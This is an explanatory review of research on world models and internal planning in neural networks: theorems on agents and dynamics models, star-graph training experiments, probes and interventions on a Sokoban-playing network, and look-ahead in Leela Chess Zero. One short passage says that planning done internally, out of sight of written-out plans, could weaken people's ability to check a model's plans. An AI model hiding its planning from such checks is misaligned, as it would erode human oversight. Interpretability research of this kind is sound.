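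|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, *p* = 0.5 and *N* = 100, so *n* = 201. If δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/180), or about 0.053, and the observer's estimate must lie between about 0.45 and 0.55. The bound is cautious in this case, because the estimate is exact. At *k* = 49, the chance of at most 49 openings is 46% and the chance of more is 54%. The worse choice has only 85% of the better one's chance of success, below the 90% the agent has to reach, so the agent must go south. At *k* = 50 the percentages are reversed and it must go north. The agent therefore switches at exactly 50, which gives an estimate of 0.5.

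Deeper goals compensate for poor performance. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed at as little as a tenth of the best possible rate, and the error bound at depth 201 rises to 0.16. Goals about nine times as deep bring it back to 0.053. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a door that opens once in a hundred attempts, the bound at depth 201 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0105, slightly more than the probability itself. An agent can meet the conditions without distinguishing this door from one that never opens.

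Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 for goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for goals of depth 200. With only 500 steps, deeper goals barely reduced the error, which stayed above 0.15. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, each agent had learned an explicit dynamics model and planned with it, although the observer had no access to the model. The experiment therefore tests the recovery method and gives no evidence that a network trained without a model will acquire one.

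### One-step goals, random choices and hidden states

The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is most likely to produce it, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about any individual transition probability. In a world where every action has the same effects, all choices are equally good, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. Multi-step goals let the observer compare repeated attempts with a threshold, and so estimate the probabilities instead of only ranking the actions.

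*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because otherwise an agent that knew nothing about the door could toss a coin between north and south and always get at least half the best possible chance of success. The guarantee is also weaker. For the door with 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.053 to 0.079.

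Cifuentes also showed that the observer can use much simpler questions. The original goals combine an enormous number of alternatives, because 50 openings in 100 attempts can come in about 10²⁹ orders. In the simpler version, the agent chooses between a run of openings and a run of failures. If a perfect agent picks two openings in a row over a single failure, then *p*² ≥ 1 − *p*, so the door must open at least about 62% of the time.

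His other extension covers agents that cannot see the true state. It holds even in a world where all states look the same, because the goals have no deadline and an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and try it as often as necessary. Only the first decision, between north and south, matters. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that the conclusion fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes, and might fail if the agent also has to be quick.

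### Whether the agent uses the model, and who has to build it

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics, but not that the agent ever runs a rollout. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it establishes that a model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning. Similarly, someone could estimate a horse's chances from a bookmaker's odds even if the bookmaker had never imagined the race.

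Cifuentes's point about wandering illustrates the gap. An agent could pass every test in his proof by storing one number for each transition, comparing that number with the threshold to choose its first move, and then walking about at random. It would contain all the transition probabilities, but it would never use one prediction as the input to the next, and it could not plan a route to the kitchen.

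An agent that was good at *all* composite goals, however, would need some general method, as with the hundred-door maze. The building with 100 rooms and four moves has 400 combinations of room and move, and any set of them can be a goal. That gives 2⁴⁰⁰ simple goals, more than 10¹²⁰, before counting the ways to order them. A dynamics model with a search procedure is the obvious candidate for the general method, but the theorem does not rule out others. To find out what a particular network does, researchers have to examine its activations, as some have done with networks that play puzzle games.

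The theorem also covers only half of the composability argument. It applies to new goals in a world whose transition probabilities stay the same, so it doesn't cover an agent that meets a jammed door. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that agents able to adapt to many such changes must have learned a causal model. Adapting to these changes takes more knowledge of the environment than pursuing new goals does.

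Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". If an agent has to learn the dynamics anyway, they argue, designers might as well build a component for the purpose and benefit from faster learning and easier inspection. This may be good engineering advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which holds for any design. An ordinary network trained until it met the theorem's conditions would have learned the dynamics without a special component. The theorem therefore supports LeCun's view that a capable agent must know what its actions lead to, but not his view that designers need to abandon language models to get one. It also doesn't guarantee that training an ordinary network will ever produce an agent that meets the conditions.

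The theorem does not cover planning in the strict sense. It defines an agent by the one action it gives for each history and goal, and the definition does not include how long the agent takes to choose. Two agents with identical policies therefore count as the same agent, even if only one of them would find better actions when given another minute.

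## Controlled training experiments: which planning strategies are found

Researchers have tested networks on small route-finding puzzles to find out which strategies training produces. A network that plans scores much higher on these puzzles than one that guesses.

### A puzzle with one hard step

Many of these experiments use the star graph, a puzzle from Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). Several branches of equal length lead out from a starting point, and the target is at the end of one of them. For example:

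```
    /— 2 — 9 — 4
  7 —— 5 — 1 — 8
    \— 3 — 6 — 0
```

The network receives the graph only as a shuffled list of connections (1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 7–5, 6–0, 2–9, 5–1, 7–2, 3–6), followed by the start, 7, and the target, 8. The correct first step is to 5, but nothing near the start distinguishes 5 from 2 or 3, since each begins a branch of the same length. To choose, the network can trace the route back from the target, from 8 to 1 to 5, or follow all three branches outward until one reaches 8. A network that picks a neighbour of the start at random is right a third of the time. Each puzzle has new random labels, so remembering the answers to earlier puzzles doesn't help.

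After the first step there is nothing left to decide, because every point has only one connection leading onward.

### How training on correct prefixes hides the problem

Bachmann and Nagarajan used teacher forcing, the standard way to train language models, to teach networks to write out the whole route. The network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. In the example, it learns to predict the 1 from an input that already contains the 5, so it only has to look up the connection that leads on from 5. The same kind of lookup then gives the 8.

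Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a network has learned the lookup, only predicting the first step can still train it to plan. After training on 200,000 examples, the networks solved new puzzles of the same shape about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers tested their explanation by supplying a random first step, the networks almost always followed that branch to its end, even when it led away from the target.

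The networks that failed included transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. Recurrence made no difference with this training method, although Garfinkel thought a recurrent network might learn to plan.

The first step is hard to learn because partial progress doesn't improve the score. Suppose the network has to choose the right one of ten operations at each step of the backward trace. There are 10³ = 1,000 possible combinations for three steps and 10⁸ for eight. If one wrong operation makes the answer no better than a guess, the score is the same however many of the others are right. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under these conditions, learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps. When they trained networks to write the route backwards (8, 1, 5, 7), every step became a lookup, and even small networks trained from scratch learned the task.

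### Predicting more than the next token

A network that has to predict further ahead can't rely on the lookup alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier tokens with placeholders, so the network had to work out the whole route from the graph. This succeeded on some of the easier graphs, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that it did not work consistently.

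In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the correct earlier tokens but added a second output to predict the token after next. On puzzles with two branches, accuracy with ordinary training stayed at 50%, the rate for guessing, at every network and dataset size they tried. With the second output, accuracy reached 100% after training on 500,000 examples. They ignored this output when they tested the network, so the improvement came entirely from what the network had learned.

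They also built a puzzle in which the route branches at every step, so the lookup never gives the answer. On this puzzle, ordinary training improved with more data and larger networks, but the second output still helped in most cases, so the cheat is only part of the problem. In a simplified two-layer network, the second output gave the first layer its own training signal. That layer learned to find the target, and the next layer then only had to step back along one connection.

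The benefit varied widely between tasks. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10% to 87% when the network had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. In Countdown, where the network combines given numbers to reach a total, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

### A limit on the depth that training discovers

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the cheat by asking only for the first step. They trained each model on puzzles of a single depth (the number of points on each branch, three in the example above), with separate runs for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. The only training signal was the correct final answer. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, so all the planning had to happen in one forward pass.

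Testing began at depth three, because at depth two a network can simply return the point next to the target. A model passed a depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches.

| Model | Training puzzles per run | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
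| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with three solved examples in the prompt | none | 7 |

The Qwen models are open-weight language models, and the last number in each name gives the parameters in billions. Qwen3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but got only two steps further.

The small transformer's success at depth three shows that ordinary training can find a planning strategy. This is consistent with the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024, because they compared different numbers of branches at depth four, and the small transformer also failed at that depth.

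A lack of layers does not explain the limit. The small transformer has eight layers, and versions with 16 and 32 also failed at depth four. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows how to build a wide enough transformer with *k* layers that looks 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is 33 steps for eight layers. As in repeated squaring, each extra layer roughly doubles the distance covered.

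The course of training fits the all-or-nothing explanation better. The networks usually first learned to name some neighbour of the start, which raised their accuracy to the guessing rate, though the small transformer did not learn even this with ten branches. Each network then either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or memorised its training puzzles and stayed at the guessing rate on new ones.

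Success was inconsistent near the depth limit. At depth five, GPT-4o succeeded with 2, 3, 5 and 10 branches but not with 4, while Qwen3-32B succeeded only with 4 and 5. Four branches are unlikely to be harder than both three and five, so luck in training probably affected the results. The larger models also had fewer training puzzles, so the table doesn't separate the effects of size and data. More runs and more data might raise the limit somewhat. Xu and colleagues doubt that data alone would remove it, because the models went from near-perfect accuracy to guessing when the depth increased by one step.

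The researchers could only prompt GPT-5.4, because OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) for this model. It reached depth five without solved examples and depth seven with them. It may have learned the strategy from other material during its original training, including easier problems of the same kind. Reaching depth seven is therefore evidence of what GPT-5.4 can do in one pass, but not of what it would discover from hard puzzles alone.

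### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues also tested models trained at depth five on deeper puzzles. These models still beat guessing at up to eight steps, though accuracy fell with depth. (The paper gives eight as the overall limit, but its results section reports that GPT-4o reached four steps beyond its training depth, which would make nine.) Language models trained directly on puzzles of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. A model can therefore carry out a strategy on puzzles from which it would not have learned that strategy.

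On deeper puzzles, many wrong answers were points on the correct branch that were not next to the start, such as 1 instead of 5 in the example. Such answers made up 95% of the errors for Qwen2.5-7B. These errors suggest that the models trace the route back from the target and sometimes stop too early.

Writing the steps down almost eliminated the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained language models to list the points from the target back to the first step, the models solved puzzles of depth 20 nearly perfectly after about 20 training updates. In a matching theoretical result, Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can teach a two-layer transformer to search graphs it has never seen and back out of dead ends, if suitably chosen training examples show every step of the search.

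The small transformer could also learn to do some of the written steps internally. Xu and colleagues first trained it on the full backward route, then removed the written points one at a time. This way, it reached depth six in a single pass when there were two branches, twice the depth it had discovered by itself. With three or more branches, it still got no further than depth three.

### Easy problems as steps towards hard ones

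Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much better results with a six-layer transformer by mixing easy and hard problems. They used graphs of many shapes and measured difficulty by how many steps a network must look ahead to choose the right first move. When the training data contained equal proportions of problems at each difficulty from 1 to 20, the network solved new problems almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues describe this result as near-perfect planning over at least 15 steps in one pass.

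Easy problems help because each additional step repeats an operation the network already performs. With ten candidate operations, a network that learns eight steps one after another has to test at most 8 × 10 = 80 possibilities, instead of 10⁸ combinations. (Gradual evolution has a similar advantage if each intermediate form is already useful.)

However, the proportion of deep problems in the training data matters. Saparov and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary random graphs, where one or two steps of look-ahead are nearly always enough. It did badly on deeper problems, even at depths that had occasionally appeared in its training data. A network trained on an even mix of problems needing up to 12 steps could solve those needing 13 or 14, but no more.

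The researchers examined the successful networks' activations and found that the networks record which points can be reached from each point, and merge these sets of reachable points from layer to layer. This is close to repeated squaring, so training produced the kind of shortcut that theorists had described. But the share of successful training runs fell towards zero as the graphs got larger, and larger networks did not learn the task more reliably.

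Writing out the search did not solve this problem either. The easy success at depth 20 was on star graphs, where the backward route never reaches a dead end. Searching a general graph requires keeping track of visited nodes and turning back when a path fails. Saparov and colleagues also used tiny networks with no earlier training.

Differences in data and network design confound the comparison between training on one depth and training on many. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training examples, against 100,000 for the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling*, and their networks could use every part of the input at once instead of only the earlier parts. A better test would train one design on the same amount of data with and without the easy problems. Still, the models that learned from depth five and then handled depths six to eight support the idea that the main difficulty is finding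 the strategy.

Star graphs are also unusually symmetrical, whereas in many real problems a partly correct approach already improves the result, which would help training find deeper strategies. Real problems may also contain cues that make planning unnecessary. Ordinary text contains both easy and hard problems, though probably far fewer hard ones than the even mix that worked best. The depth limit is therefore weak evidence about what else a language model might plan in one pass, such as the rhyme at the end of a line.

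### When the map is stored in the weights

In the experiments described so far, each input contained a new graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, instead trained networks on a single huge star graph until they had memorised its connections. Training also included the routes to some of the branch ends, and the tests used routes to the others. The networks succeeded even on massive graphs, although nothing in training guided them through the intermediate steps.

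The networks succeeded because they stored each point as a list of numbers, and points several steps apart on the same branch ended up with similar lists, even though the networks had learned the connections one pair at a time. To choose the first step, a network can pick the neighbour of the start whose list is most similar to the target's.

This is an amortised solution because it replaces a search of many steps with one comparison. The network finds the way without simulating a journey along the branch. It depends on having learned this particular graph, so a new graph would require new training. An accurate first step on a long route therefore doesn't show that a network has run a rollout.

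### Training networks to look ahead internally

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) changed both the training signal and the computation. Before the network writes a token, it feeds its last internal state back in as an extra input, and repeats this for a set number of steps. During training, each of these states has to predict a token one step further into the future. The states can influence one another, so a later prediction can correct an earlier one. For example, the first empty cell in a small Sudoku might allow either 1 or 3, but if a later cell in the same row allows only 3, the first must be 1.

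With a two-layer transformer, this method raised accuracy on 4×4 Sudoku from 78% to 93.5%, and on 9×9 Sudoku from 12.5% to 35.5%. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers reached only 80% on the smaller puzzles, so extra depth did not produce the same improvement. Feeding the states back without training them to predict future tokens also helped, but less. On mazes, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 21.5%, a difference of six mazes out of about 200, which could easily be chance. Adding the method to existing language models gave mixed results, and those models had trouble learning to look ahead.

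*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses a related method, in which the network learns to predict its own next internal state. The network solved close to 100% of the star graphs of every shape tested.

These results partly support LeCun's position, since the networks planned better when designers explicitly trained them to predict the future. But one network both predicts the future and chooses the token, without a separate dynamics model. Noci and colleagues' network is also recurrent while it looks ahead, so its success does not show that a single stateless pass can do the same.

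Xu and colleagues argue that if models can plan only a few steps internally, they have to write out longer plans, which people can check. Training models to look further ahead internally could weaken that safeguard.

### How much history an agent needs

In a star-graph task, the input contains the whole problem, but an agent that acts in the world also has to judge whether its predictions are reliable enough to act on. In *Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control*, Lago (2026) studied this in a simulation based on how infants learn to move. The agent moves a dot towards a goal with a hidden, jointed arm. It can react to the current distance from the goal or act on the predicted effects of its movements, which Lago calls prospective control. A learned gate shifts between the two according to recent prediction errors.

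The gate learned to do this only if it had a long enough record of those errors. With a record of up to four steps, it favoured neither kind of control in any condition. A weak pattern appeared at eight steps. At 32 steps, the gate clearly favoured prediction when the task allowed some error, and reaction when it required precision. Lago had expected a threshold near ten steps, the length of a complete prospective movement.

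Lago designed the two kinds of control and the gate by hand, so the experiment does not test whether an ordinary network would develop them. Predicting a short sequence of events in this way is also "not planning in the full sense", according to the paper. A stateless network could make the same judgement about when to rely on prediction only if its input included the record of errors, or if training had already fixed that judgement in its weights.

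## Inside networks trained to play Sokoban and chess

Good moves alone don't show whether a network looked ahead, so researchers have examined the activations of networks trained on Sokoban and chess. In both games, a move can have consequences many moves later, and researchers can work out the best line of play and check whether the network represents it.

### Reading activations and changing them

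A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Most probes are linear. A linear probe takes the activations at some point in the network, a list of numbers *g*, and has a list of weights *w* for each possible answer. For each answer, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. It then picks the answer with the highest total, *w* · *g*.

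Suppose a probe can predict from a maze network's activations, before the agent has moved, that the agent will pass through room D. The network may have planned a route through D, or the probe may have learned to work out the route from the maze's layout, which the activations also encode. To check, researchers train a second probe of the same kind on the raw input. If the second probe does much worse, the network must have done most of the computation needed to predict the route.

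Even then, the network might represent the route without using it to choose a move. Researchers test this with an intervention: they change the activations and observe what the network does. They use the probe's weights to choose the change. Adding *w* to *g* raises the probe's total from *w* · *g* to *w* · *g* + *w* · *w*, and the second term is always positive. If researchers strengthen the answer "through D" in this way and the agent then turns south at B, the representation affects its behaviour. A claim of planning in the loose sense needs this kind of evidence, because the simulated future has to help determine the action.

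### A Sokoban player that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. The levels in these studies have an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four target squares, and the player wins by getting every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

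Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network by trial and error on 900,000 Sokoban levels, without a dynamics model. The network received a reward for each box it pushed onto a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

The network, a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has three layers, each of which keeps a set of numbers in memory for every square of the board. Each layer updates its numbers by convolution, which combines the values at a square with those at its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, for nine layers of computation in sequence. After a billion steps of practice, it solved 99% of new levels.

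Guez and colleagues judged planning by whether an agent copes with new layouts, learns from limited data and makes good use of extra thinking time. The last is planning in the strict sense. To test it, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, even though its weights stayed fixed and the unchanged board gave it no new information.

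This meets the strict definition. However, the network's memory starts out blank, and the extra steps might help only by bringing it to the range of values it has in normal play. Researchers had to locate a plan inside the network before they could test whether the extra steps improved it.

### Arrows on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design. Their network solved 97.3% of new levels. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

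The researchers guessed that the network might store its plan square by square. For each square, they used probes to predict which side the agent would next step onto it from, and which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it play 3,000 levels and labelled the positions afterwards.

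The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square being probed, so they had 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Bush and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect probe. For box pushes, probes on the middle layer scored 0.91 to 0.93 in all four directions. Probes on the raw board scored zero in three directions and 0.31 in the fourth.

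That comparison favours the network, because the contents of one square give almost no information about where a box will go. When both kinds of probe also covered the eight neighbouring squares, the probes on the network scored 0.93 to 0.94 and those on the raw board scored 0.40 to 0.42. The network had therefore computed most of the information that the probes read.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of actions in time order. Probes that read a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so the plan seems to be stored as a map of arrows instead.

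The arrows read after each run through the layers show how the plan forms. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, for several boxes at once. In some levels, the arrows first trace a direct but blocked route, then switch to a longer one. In others, the plan swaps the targets of two boxes. Bush and colleagues take these changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans, though these are selected examples.

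They also averaged the probes' scores over 1,000 levels in which the agent had to stand still for five steps. The scores rose steadily over the 15 extra runs through the layers. They measure how well the arrows match what the agent does later, which isn't quite the same as how good the plan is. But during training, extra time began to help the network solve more levels at about the stage when the probes could first read its arrows well. This timing counts against the idea that waiting only lets the memory settle.

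For the interventions, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They weakened the arrows along the short route by adding the weights for "never" at each square, and added an arrow pointing into the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of about the same size.

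| Change to the plan | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Same, with random weights | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Same, with random weights | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the network near the short route. The remaining difference is large and shows that the network uses the arrows. However, the levels were simple, with 25 designs of each type, each in eight rotated and mirrored versions.

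### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, one of whom also worked with Bush, ran a harder test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They intervened in 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 0.86 and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Changing the arrow at a box's square redirected the box 49% of the time. In many of the failures, the new push would have ruined the level. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked.

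Another probe shows why the intervention is necessary. It predicted which box the agent would move next with an F1 score of 0.74, but changing the activations it used altered the agent's behaviour only 5.5% of the time. The network encoded this information but hardly used it, at least in the form the probe had found.

The agent also had an odd habit. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a small circle and came back to where it started without touching a box. Each step costs a little reward, so training should have removed this habit unless it was useful. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that pacing gave the network time to finish its plan, and found several kinds of evidence for this:

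- At the start of a circle, the plan was worse than at comparable moments (an F1 score of 0.51 against 0.68), and it then improved about 60% faster per step.
- When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.
- When they replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent afterwards followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% of levels.
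- When they retrained the network with a "stand still" action that cost less than walking, it replaced much of its pacing with standing still.

Training on the final score, with no reward for taking extra time, taught the network to form plans that improve with more computation and to get that computation before making an irreversible push. When the agent didn't get extra time in levels that required it, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

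However, the network benefits from only a limited amount of extra time. Six extra steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the benefit shrank slightly with more than 16. The network also didn't need longer on the levels where a standard search program had to examine more positions. It therefore plans in the strict sense, but only over a short range, whereas a search program can keep improving for as long as it runs.

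Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a number representing each plan's value and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the usual sense of generating several complete plans and picking the best.

### How the network extends a path

A year later, *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the procedure in the network's weights. The three layers have 32 channels each, 96 in total, and each channel stores one number for every square. The researchers inspected every channel and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, hold the plan. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means the plan is to push a box right from there. Separate channels hold moves for the near and the more distant future, so two boxes can pass through the same square in different directions at different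 times.

To check that these channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the researchers erased the information accumulated over earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with only 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

To move a box from the first square of a straight corridor to a target on the ninth, the plan needs eight "push right" arrows, on squares one to eight. The first layers to process the board mark a few squares next to the box and the target. Small grids of weights, called plan-extension kernels, then lengthen the path. One kernel takes an active "push right" at any square and activates "push right" at the next square to the right. Another extends the path to the left, working back from the target. If each round adds one arrow at each end, the path is complete after four rounds instead of eight.

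Other kernels let the path turn, but their weights are smaller, so a path normally continues straight until something stops it. Walls and targets contribute negative values that keep paths from running through them. The kernels that lengthen a path also carry negative values back along it, so a path that leads nowhere fades from its far end to its beginning. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers removed the weights that connect "down" and "right", both routes stayed active.

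Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a transition model, another term for a dynamics model. The description fits in one important respect, which is that a kernel's output can be its next input. A kernel takes an arrow at one square and produces an arrow at the next, so the same rule builds paths the network has never seen. Training therefore produced a composable rule without a designer adding a component for it. This supports the view that planning needs a dynamics model, but goes against the view that designers must build one in.

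This model, though, covers much less than the function *f* in the maze example. It treats each box separately and predicts where a path can go next, but the network has no single representation of the whole board after several pushes.

The researchers' "value function" is further from the textbook version. It is the strength of the activations along a path, which determines which of two competing routes the network keeps. Training penalized the agent for every step, yet these strengths don't depend on a path's length. The network tends to choose short routes because a short path reaches the target first and then suppresses the others. This partly reconciles the paper with the earlier failure to find a value for each plan. The network does develop several routes and keep one, but it does so through competition between path fragments, without adding up the merits of complete plans.

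Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. It has a modest form of agency, since it chooses pushes for their expected effects, and in examples from Bush and colleagues it redrew its routes when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. But its weights fix its goal, which applies to one game. Taufeeque's group's account of how the network works is incomplete, because they could not label 21 of the channels and don't know why paths tend to grow towards a box or target when the two are at most 10 to 15 squares apart.

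### How much the design contributed

Guez and colleagues described their network as having only standard components and no special structure for planning. But their comparison suggests that those components suit Sokoban unusually well.

| Network | Keeps a memory between steps | Convolution on the grid | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | yes | yes | 99% |
| ResNet | no | yes | 96% |
| Simple convolutional network | no | yes | 92% |
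| LSTM | yes | no | 74% |

The LSTM, a standard recurrent network, stored its memory as a plain list of numbers with no link to squares on the board. It did worst, and a network of this type gained nothing from extra thinking time, so recurrence alone was not enough to produce that benefit.

The plan-extension kernels suggest why convolution helps so much. What happens to a box depends only on the squares next to it, and convolution applies the same weights to every square, so the network can learn once how to lengthen a path and do it anywhere on the board. Without convolution, it might have to learn this separately for each of the 64 squares. Recurrence then repeats the operation over time. Because the design supplied the repetition, training only had to find the operation to repeat, whereas a transformer trained on star graphs has to learn the repetition as well.

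The training conditions also made learning easier than in the star-graph experiments. A network earns a reward for getting one box onto a target, even if it never finishes the level. The levels also range from easy to hard. When Guez and colleagues trained on 1,000 levels instead of 900,000, the network solved a smaller share even of its training levels. They suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to help the network learn harder ones. The mixed problems played a similar role in Saparov and colleagues' experiments.

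The network also fails on some long routes that a general procedure would handle. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final layers so that it could run on larger boards, then tested it on simple zigzag corridors. It solved them up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16, however long it waited. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man, but that game is also played on a grid. They leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

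The ResNet is a stateless feedforward network, so it is closest to the case that Carlsmith and Garfinkel discussed. Bush and colleagues examined one with 24 blocks of two convolutional layers each. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's own steps up to about the sixteenth. This order would make sense if the network first computed where the boxes should go and then how the agent could get behind them. In two of four example levels, the arrows formed a complete solution by the tenth block.

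Interventions changed this network's behaviour too, but they had to be four times as strong as in the main experiment. They worked best in the first block, where the probes read the plan less accurately than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that an early plan is easier to change than a finished one, which is plausible but untested.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar map of box directions in their own ResNet, with an F1 score of 0.845, though they report only probes for this network. The network's plan improved from the early to the middle layers within a single pass, but not from one step to the next, because the network recomputes everything at each step.

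A stateless network can therefore build up a plan layer by layer, and there is preliminary evidence that it acts on the plan, which would be planning in the loose sense. It still can't plan in the strict sense, as Garfinkel's objection implies. Garfinkel's guess that loose planning would take a huge number of layers looks too pessimistic for a small board with local rules, where 48 layers seem to be enough for many levels.

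### Looking ahead in a single pass at chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaGo, combines a network with a search. Its policy network is also stateless, taking a position and giving a probability for every legal move in one pass. The version researchers have studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so its activations belong to particular squares. Chess is much less local than Sokoban, since a bishop can cross the board in one move.

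Leela's network learned from the results of a search, as did the networks in AlphaGo's successors, but the Sokoban networks did not. Any look-ahead inside Leela's network therefore developed by imitating a planner. It is evidence that one pass through a network can contain look-ahead, but weaker evidence that training on wins and losses alone would produce it.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found the first signs that Leela's network represents future moves and uses them. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move. They discarded puzzles that a weaker version of the network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those, and puzzles that Leela got wrong. This left about 22,500.

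In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner and colleagues number these moves one to three, counting Black's capture as the second. If the network chooses the knight move because it has computed the checkmate that follows, its activations at h4 should affect that choice, even though the first move doesn't involve h4.

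The researchers tested this with activation patching. They changed the position slightly so that the winning move no longer worked but the weaker network's choice was hardly affected. They ran Leela on both positions, copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run, and let the calculation continue. If the probability of the correct move dropped, that square held information the network needed.

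In the tenth layer, patching the destination of the third move would, on average, lower a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the destination of the first move, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle would lower it only to 37% on average.

They then looked for how this information reaches the first move. Each of Leela's transformer layers contains several attention heads, which copy information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Leela's heads contain about 1.5 million connections between pairs of squares. Cutting only the connection between these two destinations in this head would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same head had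 a much smaller effect.

Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. To test whether the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after the third move, they cut the links leading out of that move's destination square in the relevant heads. A probe could also identify the best third move with 92% accuracy.

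These results satisfy the loose definition in the selected positions, because a representation of a future move helps determine the present one. They don't show that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the square of the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the other 17%.

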